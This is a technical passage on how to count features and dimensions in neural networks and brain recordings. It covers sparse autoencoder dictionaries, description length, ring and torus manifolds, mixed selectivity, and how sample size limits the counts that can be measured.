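Errors in the dictionary also affect F, though weighting by use reduces the effect of some of them. If a latent with share p splits into s equal parts that are active on different inputs, H rises by p ln s, so F is multiplied by sᵖ. Splitting one latent with a 1% share into ten in this way raises F by only 2.3%, but splitting every latent into ten makes F ten times larger.

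Bereska and colleagues hoped to detect split latents by finding latents that are always active together. They abandoned an eigenvalue analysis of the latents because they believed the covariance matrix could have rank at most m. That limit applies to the neurons' activations, but not to latents computed with a ReLU. In the code h = f₁ − f₂, the latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) come from one neuron, yet their covariance matrix has rank two. More importantly, the parts of a split feature are often active on different inputs, so searching for latents that are active together would miss them.

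F depends only on the shares, not on the directions, so two dictionaries trained from different seeds could have no directions in common and still give exactly the same F. Agreement between runs would show that F is reproducible, but not that the runs had found the same features.

### The shortest description

F is calculated for a given dictionary, but information theory can also help to choose the dictionary's width. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations, meaning the one that takes the least information to write down. A wider dictionary takes more information to store, but sparser activations take less. In synthetic data with 32 dimensions, the curve of reconstruction error against total information "bounced" at the true number of features. According to the note, a similar bounce in real data would be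 significant evidence that real features exist.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed the idea using the principle of minimum description length. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, they choose the one whose latent activations take the fewest bits to send. If k of J latents are active and each activation takes B bits, the total is at most about

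k(B + log₂ J),

because log₂ J bits identify each active latent. They applied this to a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, of which 65 were active at a time. With 7 bits per activation, it needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 neuron activations at the same precision, though the dictionary loses 7% of the variance. Doubling the width would add one bit per active latent, so it would save bits only if 62 or fewer latents were then enough.

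At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its cost as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the 7 bits by log₂ J instead of adding them. The corrected cost is still above 1,405 bits, so their conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

A real dataset, however, needs only one latent for each activation vector it contains. With a billion vectors, such a dictionary would describe each vector in about 37 bits, far below 1,405. But storing it would take 5,376 bits per latent, and therefore per vector, which rules it out. Storing the 25,000-latent dictionary adds only 0.13 bits per vector. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) includes dictionary storage in its comparisons. Because a dictionary is stored only once, it adds fewer bits per vector as the dataset grows, so the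 best width can increase even though the network stays the same. The best width also depends on how much error we accept.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, while narrower dictionaries learned small fragments and wider ones learned nearly whole digits. This result is sensible, but the autoencoders were trained on the images themselves, not on a network's activations.

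Minimising description length can also limit feature splitting. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both. The three-latent dictionary always has fewer active latents on average, so sparsity alone favours it. If the features are independent, though, two latents take 0.94 bits per input and three take 0.95, so the shorter description has the correct number. But if the features occur together on 5% of inputs, three latents take only 0.86 bits, and the method counts three features instead of two.

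Comparing description lengths normally means training many dictionaries. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) avoids this by adding a penalty for every direction the dictionary uses at all, so training determines how many directions to keep. The number still depends on how large that penalty is relative to the reconstruction error.

The shortest description may use small blocks of directions rather than single directions. *Structuring Sparsity* compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones whose latents are such blocks, on activations from the image model DINOv3. The block versions needed fewer bits at every width tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best.

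### The lengths of feature directions

In toy models, where the true directions are known, Guo and colleagues count represented features using only the directions' lengths. If feature i's direction has length sᵢ, their count is

r = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + … + sₙ⁴),

which is the participation ratio of the squared lengths. Unlike F, it doesn't give a feature less weight for being rare, provided that the network gives it a full-length direction.

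With 10,000 equally common features and an average of 50 active, r was larger than m at every width tested. It grew with the width until it reached n at the critical width, and r/m peaked near that width. So a narrow network could leave out many features and still represent more features than it has dimensions.

Lengths also help interpret the fractional dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues, where a value close to zero can mean either that the network has dropped the feature or that the feature shares its dimensions with many others. Bal distinguishes the two by checking whether the feature's squared length is below 0.1. Bal also found that stopping training too early can look like superposition. In a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature could have had its own dimension, about 82% of features appeared to share dimensions when each was absent 99% of the time.

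We can compute r from the directions of a sparse autoencoder, which are available for real networks. But many autoencoders fix the length of every learned direction at 1, so r would equal the dictionary width.

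## What if one variable occupies many dimensions?

All of these counts assume that each feature has one direction. But a single variable, such as the way an animal is facing, can spread over many directions, so principal components and latents can both outnumber the variables.

### A ring that fills many dimensions

Many brain cells respond most strongly to one preferred value of a variable and less to values further away. A plot of such a cell's response against the variable, called its tuning curve, is shaped like a bump. Suppose a population of cells encodes an angle, their tuning curves all have the same shape, and their preferred angles are evenly spaced around the circle. The population's activity then lies on a ring, and the angle is the only thing that varies.

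Write the angle as a number x between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full turn. If cell j prefers the angle aⱼ, its response is

g(x − aⱼ) = exp(−(x − aⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the width of the bump and x − aⱼ is the shorter way round the circle. Fourier analysis rewrites this curve as a constant plus waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles per turn. The wave with p cycles is

cos 2πp(x − aⱼ) = cos 2πpaⱼ cos 2πpx + sin 2πpaⱼ sin 2πpx.

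The frequency-p part of every cell's response is a mixture of the same two functions of the angle, cos 2πpx and sin 2πpx, in proportions that depend on the cell. Each frequency therefore adds two dimensions to the population's activity. If all angles are equally common, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated and these pairs of dimensions are the principal components, each with variance proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²).

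A wide bump is almost a single wave, so the ring lies nearly in a plane. A narrow bump contains many high-frequency waves, and each frequency extends the ring into two more dimensions. The table gives this formula's results for a large population without noise.

| Tuning width σ | Components for 80% | Components for 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72° | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 36° | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
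| 18° | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 3.6° | 29 | 44 | 39 |

The activity encodes one variable in every row. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) derives these eigenvalues and shows that the number of components needed to explain any fixed share of the variance grows as 1/σ, and is about 0.44/σ for 95%. The derivation doesn't subtract the mean activity first, but subtracting it lowers the count by at most one. The same scaling holds approximately when the preferred values are randomly spaced, or when the variable runs along a line, as time does, instead of a circle.

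The bumps don't have to be Gaussian either. A function concentrated in a small region always has a spread-out Fourier transform, which is known as an uncertainty principle. So if N evenly spaced tuning curves each overlap with only K curves, counting themselves, at least N/K eigenvalues are non-zero. For example, a thousand cells whose tuning curves each overlap with 20 must occupy at least 50 dimensions.

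A component count overstates the number of variables more in some brain areas than in others. De and Chaudhuri expect only a modest error for head-direction cells, which have broad tuning. But a place cell in a rat's hippocampus may be tuned so narrowly that it responds in less than 1% of a large enclosure.

### Several variables at once

The error grows much faster when each cell responds only to a particular combination of values. The population's activity then contains a wave for every combination of frequencies, so each added variable multiplies the number of dimensions. When the tuning width is a tenth of each variable's range, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 4 components for one variable, 24 for two and 130 for three. For eight variables, De and Chaudhuri report more than 600,000 components, even with tuning they describe as broad.

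If each of the eight variables had its own group of cells, the total dimensionality would only be the sum of the groups' dimensionalities. Eight rings with a tuning width of 36° take 31 components to explain 95% of the variance. Both arrangements have the same number of variables, so the dimensionality mostly reflects how the cells combine them.

Dimensionality can grow exponentially with the number of variables even when tuning is broad. In De and Chaudhuri's second family of models, a cell's response is a product of functions, one for each variable, and these functions can be broad, such as a gradual step from low to high. Models of attention often work this way, with attention scaling a cell's response to a stimulus. Each eigenvalue of the whole population is then a product of one eigenvalue from each variable. If there are ten variables, and each alone would give two eigenvalues with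 80% and 20% of the variance, together they give 1,024 eigenvalues, and capturing 95% of the variance takes 345 components.

These calculations are for idealised populations with enough cells to cover every combination. A real recording cannot have more dimensions than cells, so it would show only part of the growth.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neuroscientists describe a neuron whose response depends on several variables as having mixed selectivity. Its effect on dimensionality is easiest to see with variables that take only two values. Let a, b and c each be −1 or 1, which gives eight conditions. Any neuron's average responses to them can be written as

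r₀ + r₁a + r₂b + r₃c + r₄ab + r₅ac + r₆bc + r₇abc,

because eight coefficients are enough to match any eight numbers.

A neuron that responds to one variable, or to a weighted sum of the variables, has zeros for the last four coefficients. The activity of a population of such neurons has at most three dimensions after centring, and the eight conditions form the corners of a box. If the neurons also respond to products of the variables in sufficiently different ways, the activity has seven dimensions, not eight, because centring removes the constant term r₀. Ten binary variables could fill 1,023 dimensions in the same way.

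The extra dimensions make more information available to a linear readout, which sorts the conditions into two groups by comparing a weighted sum of the neurons' activations with a threshold. There are 256 ways to sort eight conditions into two labelled groups. With the three-dimensional box, a linear readout can produce only 104 of them, and it can't detect whether a and b are equal, for example. With seven dimensions, it can produce all 256.

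Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys show that the brain can use such combinations extensively. The monkeys saw two objects in turn and had to remember both objects and their order. The first object was one of four, the second was one of the other three, and the memory test was either recognition or recall, which makes 24 conditions defined by three variables. There are 2²⁴ ways to sort these conditions into two groups. The researchers counted how many of these a linear readout could produce and used the base-2 logarithm of that count as the dimensionality.

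During the delay after the second object, the estimated dimensionality came close to its maximum of 24. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable gave fewer than eight dimensions. The researchers had recorded 237 neurons. To estimate the dimensionality of larger populations, they created extra neurons by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses.

The logarithm is better understood as a measure of what a linear readout can do with the activity than as a number of principal components. In the noise-free box, for example, the 104 possible sortings would give a dimensionality of 6.7 instead of three.

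The dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, although the same variables defined the conditions. This suggests that the monkeys relied on the combinations, but evidence from other experiments is mixed. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found that cells in the retrosplenial cortex of mice carried 86% less information about a combination of two cues on error trials. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found no decrease in its score for how strongly neurons in prefrontal cortex responded to combinations, which averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. However, that score describes individual neurons, and the dimensionality of a population also depends on how much its neurons differ from one another.

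### Two coordinates in six dimensions

For grid cells, both the variables and the linear dimensions are fairly well known. Each of these cells, found in the entorhinal cortex, fires at many places in a room, arranged in a hexagonal pattern. The cells belong to groups called modules, in which every cell has the same pattern but shifted by a different amount. Because the pattern repeats, a module's activity specifies only the animal's position within one repeating tile of the pattern. This position takes two coordinates, and both wrap around, so the activity should lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

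The firing rate of an idealised grid cell is a sum of three waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart. *One-shot entorhinal maps enable flexible navigation in novel environments* splits each wave into a cosine and a sine, as for the ring. The activity of a grid-cell module therefore has six linear dimensions, with a ring in each of three planes. The position on the third ring follows from the positions on the other two, so only two coordinates are independent. If the three waves are equally strong and the animal visits all positions equally often, the six eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is 6.

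Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues tested for the torus in six modules from three rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022). They reduced each module's activity to its first six principal components, then placed a growing ball around each data point. A torus should produce one connected piece, two loops and one cavity that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. All six modules had these topological features while the rats searched for food in an open area, and the features persisted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

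Gardner and colleagues chose to keep six components, so finding the torus doesn't by itself show that six is the right number. Their better evidence is that the first six components explained an especially large share of the variance, and that the rat's position predicted later components much less well. So about six dimensions carry the position, though the activity as a whole has more than six.

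*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the torus even in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still, so the torus isn't merely a copy of the animal's path through a two-dimensional room. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in making it appear (*The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*).

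A torus can fit in fewer than six dimensions. An ordinary doughnut fits in three, and two flat rings in perpendicular planes make a torus in four.

### Circles in language models

Researchers have also found rings in language models, with the days of the week or the months arranged in calendar order. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied little except in one concept. In the leading principal components, the activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth, curved shapes. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

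Quantities that don't repeat, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text, follow open curves instead. Gurnee and colleagues studied this count in 2025. The calculation for tuned cells applies to it too. If a layer represented the count with bump-shaped responses whose width was 5% of the count's range, it would take about nine components to capture 95% of the variance from this one number.

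*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces these shapes to simple correlations in text. The argument resembles the one for tuned cells. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Each row of their covariance matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above, so the matrix's eigenvectors are waves around the year. One eigenvector represents all the months rising together. If neighbouring months are the most strongly correlated, the next two eigenvectors are the cosine and sine of one yearly cycle, which together place the months around a ring.

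A ring of months can come from twelve separate features instead of one angle. Prieto and colleagues demonstrated this with a small autoencoder that compressed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and a 1,000-dimensional hidden layer. Each month was a separate yes-or-no feature, because a passage could mention several months or none. The two leading components of the twelve learned directions still arranged the months in a ring.

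A linear decoder recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98. The twelve months can appear in any combination, and two coordinates could hardly specify which ones are present, so the month directions must also differ outside the plane of the ring. The plane shows only the strongest pattern in how the directions overlap.

Prieto and colleagues contrast these features with ones that encode a value. They trained a second network to work out the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as whether one lies north-west of another. The network arranged the cities as a map, with one direction for each coordinate, so the best count is two features rather than 1,000. Correlations between cities couldn't explain the map, because each pair appeared only once. The network was 98% accurate, and still 93% accurate when only the two coordinate directions varied. Removing them reduced the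 accuracy to 22%.

Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds by checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This test is hard to apply to months in a language model because both explanations predict a ring. Neighbouring months occur together more often, but a model could also use an angle to calculate dates. Prieto and colleagues leave such cases to future research.

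Measuring the dimensionality doesn't distinguish several features from one variable either. Twelve activation vectors, one for each month, can span up to eleven dimensions after centring, whether they are twelve features or twelve points on one sharply bending ring. The smooth changes that Bhalla and colleagues observed between days are also ambiguous, because a point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday could be an intermediate angle or a mixture of two separate features.

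Texts that mention several months would better show whether the model represents months as separate features or as a single angle. If the months are separate features, a text about January and July can activate both directions, and a decoder can recover both months. If the model represents only an angle, at least one of the months would be lost, because an angle cannot take two values at once.

### How a sparse dictionary covers a curve

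A latent in a sparse autoencoder can only scale one direction, so it cannot represent an angle by itself. Suppose the activations lie on a flat ring of radius 1. Four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at a time. The sparsity penalty applies to the sum of their activations, which averages 1.27 around the ring.

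Eight evenly spaced latents can also reconstruct every point exactly, using only the two nearest to it. The average sum then falls to 1.05, and with 24 latents it is 1.006. The training objective doesn't penalize the number of latents, so a wide dictionary can lower its loss by covering the ring with many latents that each respond to a short arc. Interpretability researchers call this tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on such a ring and found that it could take dozens of latents for the loss to level off.

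They then asked how a dictionary would divide its latents between tiling and finding new features. Suppose feature i is active with probability pᵢ and receives Jᵢ latents. Their model assumes that the total loss is

p₁L₁(J₁) + p₂L₂(J₂) + …,

where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it is active. An on-or-off feature needs one latent, and any more are useless. For a curve or surface, the loss may keep falling, say as J^(−β).

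Training should add each latent where it lowers the loss most. Suppose the i-th most common on-or-off feature has a probability proportional to 1/i^(1+α). Once the dictionary has latents for D of these features, a latent for the next one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to D^(−(1+α)). Adding a latent to a common surface that already has M lowers the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(1+β)). The best division of latents makes these two reductions equal, so D grows as M^((1+β)/(1+α)).

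If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1 and the surface takes up a larger share of the latents as the dictionary grows. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, when the number of latents on the surface grows tenfold, the number of discovered features grows only 6.3-fold. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, and the rest of its latents tiled a single common surface.

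A ring is unlikely to cause this problem. In the example, the amount by which the average sum exceeds 1 shrinks as 1/J², so β is 2. But on a surface with more dimensions, adding latents brings neighbours closer together more slowly. The same reasoning gives a β of 2/d for a d-dimensional surface, so β is below 0.5 only if d is greater than four.

The model offers another explanation for the scaling of dictionaries on GPT-4, whose error fell as J^(−0.163) towards a constant. This exponent could describe how quickly the features become rarer. It could equally be the β of a few common surfaces, in which case we could infer little from it about the number of features. Under the model, the loss eventually falls with whichever exponent is smaller.

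Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they varied the distance from the centre as well as the direction, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. If a language model's activations vary in strength like this, curved features may not use many latents.

Bhalla and colleagues provide some evidence from a real model. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curved concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well beyond the small number of latents that could in principle span the curve's linear dimensions. They call this dilution, because many partly redundant latents share the curve.

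Some latents responded to a small range of a concept's values, such as one day of the week. When the concept was the calendar year, most dictionaries had latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. So even a variable that seems to be a single number can be divided in more than one way.

Merging latents with similar directions wouldn't reliably correct the count. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and tested which measures of similarity would group them correctly. Comparing their directions failed, while measures based on which latents were active together did much better. The test was small, but the result makes sense geometrically, because latents for distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions.

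They also suggest that tiling helps explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree, because a rotated set of latents covers a ring equally well. On a flat ring, this couldn't explain the unstable latents in GPT-2, which had no match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in most other runs. If at least four evenly spaced latents cover the ring, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so its cosine with that latent is above 0.7. The explanation could work for a curve that bends through many dimensions.

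### Directions, subspaces and variables

A count of features therefore needs a stated unit. If a layer represents the day of the week as an angle on a flat ring, one variable occupies one two-dimensional subspace, and a dictionary might use seven latents for it. Although the angle's cosine and sine each have their own direction and could be counted as two features, they can't vary independently, because their squares always add up to 1, and neither alone specifies the day. A city's two coordinates are different, because each has a meaning without the other.

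Michaud and colleagues extend the linear feature model to let one feature occupy many dimensions. Each feature has its own subspace, and its value is a list of coordinates within that subspace. When every feature has one coordinate, this is the original model.

The choice of unit also changes what superposition means. Bhalla and colleagues define it as occurring when the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than m, the number of dimensions in the layer. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 400 three-dimensional features would be in superposition because their dimensions add up to 1,200, even though there are fewer features than dimensions in the layer.

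## How much do the measured numbers depend on the inputs sampled?

We can count only the directions, subspaces or variables that vary across the inputs we use. The covariance matrix of P activation vectors has rank at most P − 1, so 100 different texts, with one vector from each, can reveal at most 99 dimensions in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Without noise, running each text a thousand times gives 100,000 vectors but no more dimensions.

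Activation vectors from 100 texts, one per text, span at most 100 dimensions, but the texts can activate many more features than that. If each text activates 20 features and no two texts share any, the sample activates 2,000 features. However, we can't tell from the 100 vectors alone which 20 features make up each one.

A feature that is never active in the sample doesn't affect any statistic of the activations, and one that is always active at the same strength doesn't affect their covariance matrix. For example, a sample of only French texts may not reveal that the layer distinguishes French from other languages.

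### The task sets a ceiling

Counting inputs isn't enough when they vary continuously, because nearly identical inputs usually produce nearly identical activity. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, describe a measure called neural task complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct activity patterns that could appear during an experiment. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, give the formula. If the task has K parameters, Rⱼ is the range of parameter j, and ℓⱼ is how far that parameter must move before the activity changes appreciably, then

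NTC = C × (R₁/ℓ₁) × (R₂/ℓ₂) × … × (R_K/ℓ_K),

where C is a constant. They prove that the participation ratio of the trial-averaged activity cannot exceed either NTC or the number of recorded neurons, m. For a finite set of P separate stimuli, NTC is simply P.

Their example is a monkey reaching in eight directions, a task with two parameters, time and direction. Each parameter contributes a factor of √(2/π), or about 0.8, multiplied by its range and divided by the interval over which the activity changed appreciably. The reach lasted 600 milliseconds and the activity changed over 126, so time contributes 0.8 × 600/126, or 3.8. Direction covers 6.28 radians and the activity changed over 1.82, so direction contributes 2.75. Multiplying the two gives an NTC of 10.5. The measured participation ratio was 7.1, although the researchers had recorded 109 neurons. A second monkey had an NTC of 8.6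 and a participation ratio of 4.6, with 42 neurons recorded.

Recording more neurons would not have raised the measured dimensionality much. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the monkey's motor cortex would have a participation ratio of at most 10.5 in this task. As a check, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues discarded a third or two-thirds of the first monkey's neurons and reanalysed parts of the task. The dimensionality stayed largely the same. They argue that low dimensionality is evidence of a constraint in the circuit only if it is far below both m and NTC.

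Despite its name, neural task complexity depends on the neurons as well as the task. The distances ℓⱼ come from the neurons' responses, so more narrowly tuned neurons would shorten them and raise the upper bound on dimensionality, just as narrow tuning raised the dimensionality of the ring.

The same caution applies to the 14 principal components that GPT-2 needed for controlled prompts about times and dates.

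### Short recordings and few conditions

Zhao and colleagues work out how the measured dimensionality grows with the length of a recording. Successive moments of brain activity are similar, so a recording of length T contains only about T/τ independent samples, where τ is the time over which the activity stays correlated. For recordings much longer than τ, their result can be written as

1/PR(T) = 1/PR(∞) + τ/T,

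where PR(∞) is the participation ratio of an endless recording under the same conditions. This is the correction for P inputs that Chun and colleagues found, with T/τ in place of P.

In the cortex, τ is often around 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so it gives ten independent samples. With that many samples, a long-run participation ratio of 50 would be measured as 8.3, and a ratio of 200 as 9.5. Measuring the ratio of 200 to within 10% would take three minutes of activity under constant conditions. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting dimensionality for several recording lengths, along with τ.

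The formula also holds for average responses to different conditions, such as different pictures, with the number of conditions replacing T/τ. In published recordings from prefrontal cortex, the number of dimensions rose with the number of task blocks about as Zhao and colleagues predicted for a randomly connected network. The comparison is approximate because the published dimension counts come from the 80% rule instead of the participation ratio.

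With noisy single trials, neurons and stimuli can partly substitute for each other. If the noiseless responses lie near a d-dimensional subspace, Gao and Ganguli find that estimating d roughly requires more than d neurons, more than d stimuli, and

SNR × √(mP) > d,

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of each neuron. With d = 20 and an SNR of 0.1, the product mP must exceed 40,000. A hundred neurons and just over 400 stimuli would do, and so would 400 neurons and just over 100 stimuli.

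### Gratings, films and tastes

Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, tested whether more complex stimuli produce higher-dimensional activity. They recorded 61 neurons in one anaesthetised macaque and 81 in another during three 30-second films: moving gratings (striped patterns), natural scenes, and white noise. Explaining 90% of the variance in the films' pixels took 24 dimensions for the gratings, 64 for the natural scenes and 459 for the noise. In both animals, the dimensionality of the neurons' average responses followed the same order, lowest for the gratings and highest for the noise.

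The differences were much smaller in the neurons than in the pixels. The three films together had 500 pixel dimensions, but no combination of films produced more than 39 dimensions in the first animal's responses or 52 in the second's. These counts could not have exceeded 61 and 81, the numbers of neurons recorded. Cowley and colleagues make no claims about the absolute dimensionality of visual cortex, because the measured value depends on their thresholds and on which neurons they recorded.

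The length of the sample also affected which film produced responses with more dimensions. In one-second windows, responses to the natural film had no more dimensions than responses to the gratings. Successive frames of a natural scene look alike, while every second of the gratings film contained at least three orientations. In longer windows, responses to the natural film had more dimensions because the film kept producing new patterns. When the researchers shuffled the time points, responses to the natural film had more dimensions even in one-second windows.

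They also showed the films to an artificial network trained to recognise objects in photographs. In its first layer, the films had the same order of dimensionality as in the monkeys' neurons. In deeper layers, the dimensionality fell for the gratings and the noise but rose for the natural scenes. Inputs therefore reveal what a layer can represent only if they vary in properties that the layer responds to. White noise is varied, but it contains few of the objects that the network has learned to recognise.

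A stimulus can also reduce dimensionality compared with no stimulus. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016) reports recordings from 27 groups of three to nine neurons in the taste cortex of rats. The participation ratio averaged 2.6 in the five seconds before an event such as a taste, and 2.0 in the five seconds after a taste. With each added neuron, it rose by 0.26 before the event and by 0.13 after a taste.

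The difference remained when Mazzucato and colleagues matched the number and length of the trials. Without that matching, sampling alone could have caused a difference like this, since the first figure used 73 to 129 trials per session and the second only 7 to 11 for each taste. The researchers suggest that the activity moves through many states when nothing is happening, and that a taste temporarily confines it to a more stereotyped sequence.

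They also analysed each of the four tastes separately, so the lower figure leaves out the differences between them. Someone studying how the cortex distinguishes salt from sugar would need to analyse the tastes together. With a language model, we can likewise measure the variation among texts on one subject or among texts on many.

### How many features does a sample contain?

For features, we can calculate the effect of sample size directly. Suppose feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. The probability that it is inactive on one random input is 1 − pᵢ, and the probability that it is inactive on all T independent inputs is (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ. The expected number of features that are active at least once is therefore

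E(T) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵀ],

where the sum runs over all n features. The features themselves need not be independent, because expected values add up even for correlated features.

A feature that is active on one input in a billion has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about three billion inputs. But one appearance isn't enough for a dictionary to learn it, because a single activation vector is a sum of many features plus noise, and nothing in it separates the rare feature from the others. Learning the rare feature requires many examples in which it occurs alongside different features, and enough of them to affect training.

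Suppose a layer has a million features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do. The i-th most common feature is active on a fraction 1/i of inputs, so about 14 features are active on an average input. The table gives the expected number of features that appear at least once and at least 100 times. The threshold of 100 is illustrative, because the number of examples a dictionary needs to learn a feature depends on the feature's strength, the noise and the training method.

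| Inputs, T | Features active at least once | Features active at least 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 277,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 852,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 | all but about 4 | 101,000 |
| 100,000,000 | all | 965,000 |

After a million inputs, 85% of the features have appeared, but only 1% have appeared 100 times. Seeing most features 100 times takes roughly a hundred times as many inputs as seeing most of them once.

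Real samples of text contain fewer features than the formula implies, because the words in a document aren't independent. An article about Uruguay repeatedly activates many of the same features, so a million words from a thousand documents will usually contain fewer different features than a million words from a million documents. Similarly, a long recording of slowly changing activity contains few independent samples.

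### Features nobody has seen

Ecologists estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet caught mainly from the number they have caught only once or twice. If nearly every species in the sample has turned up many times, few are probably missing. Anne Chao's widely used estimator adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of species observed, where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

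In the example with a million features, Chao's estimator would give about 215,000 from 10,000 inputs, 645,000 from 100,000 and 982,000 from a million. The estimate is much closer to the true number than the raw count is, but it is a lower bound, and someone with only the smallest sample couldn't tell that the true number is almost five times as large.

Estimates from the larger samples can also be far too low. If the layer had another million features, each active on one input in a billion, a sample of a million inputs would contain about 1,000 of them. Chao's estimate would rise only from 982,000 to 985,000, although the true number had doubled. No estimator can correct this without an assumption about how common the unseen features are, because a sample contains almost no information about features too rare to appear in it.

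Predicting how many new features a larger sample would contain is easier, but only for modest increases. In 1956, Irving Good and George Toulmin showed that if we collect t times as many additional observations as we already have, the expected number of new species is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …,

where fⱼ is the number of species seen exactly j times. For t up to 1, which at most doubles the sample, the formula works well. At t = 10, the tenth term is multiplied by ten billion, so miscounting by one the species seen ten times changes the prediction by ten billion.

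Features are harder to count than species because someone using a dictionary has to decide whether two latents are the same feature, whereas an ecologist can usually tell whether two animals belong to the same species. A latent that responds once because of noise adds to f₁, the number that affects these estimates most, and so does a fragment of a split feature if it is rare enough. If the dictionary stays fixed while the sample grows, the number of latents that have been active levels off at the number of live latents, whatever the value of n.

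### Concept frequency in language models

In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues chose concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked whether dictionaries of different widths had a latent for each one. Dictionaries were more likely to have latents for concepts that occurred more often in the training data, and wider dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For a dictionary with 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

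We would expect such a threshold if dictionaries learn features roughly in order of frequency. In the Zipf example, the J most common features are exactly those active on at least 1/J of inputs. Finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then take a dictionary with about a billion live latents and a training sample with many examples of the concept.

A dictionary can lack a latent for a concept that the model can name. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. The boroughs without latents may have features too rare for the dictionary to learn, or the model may represent some of them as combinations of more general features, in which case no separate feature is missing. Searching for latents that match known concepts can't distinguish these explanations, so it shows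 which concepts a dictionary covers but not how many features the model has.

### Different texts, different dictionaries

If frequency determines what a dictionary learns, changing the texts should change the dictionary even when the model stays the same. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this using a direction in a small Qwen chat model's activations that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Dictionaries trained on conversations could reconstruct this direction accurately from a few latents, while dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages, books and code, did much worse. Refusals are common in conversations with chatbots but rare in the Pile, so a latent for them would do little to reduce a dictionary's error on the Pile.

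Specialised texts have a similar effect. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for Gemma-2 models on medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained up to 20% more variance than dictionaries trained on general text, and they had latents for specific clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. A general dictionary of the same width divides its latents among many more subjects.

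Neither result means that the model gained or lost features. The specialised dictionary has more medical features because it was trained on more medical text, and it presumably lacks features for poetry or computer code. Combining dictionaries trained on different subjects would cover more of the model's features, but the total would include many duplicates, since features for grammar and common words are useful in all kinds of text.

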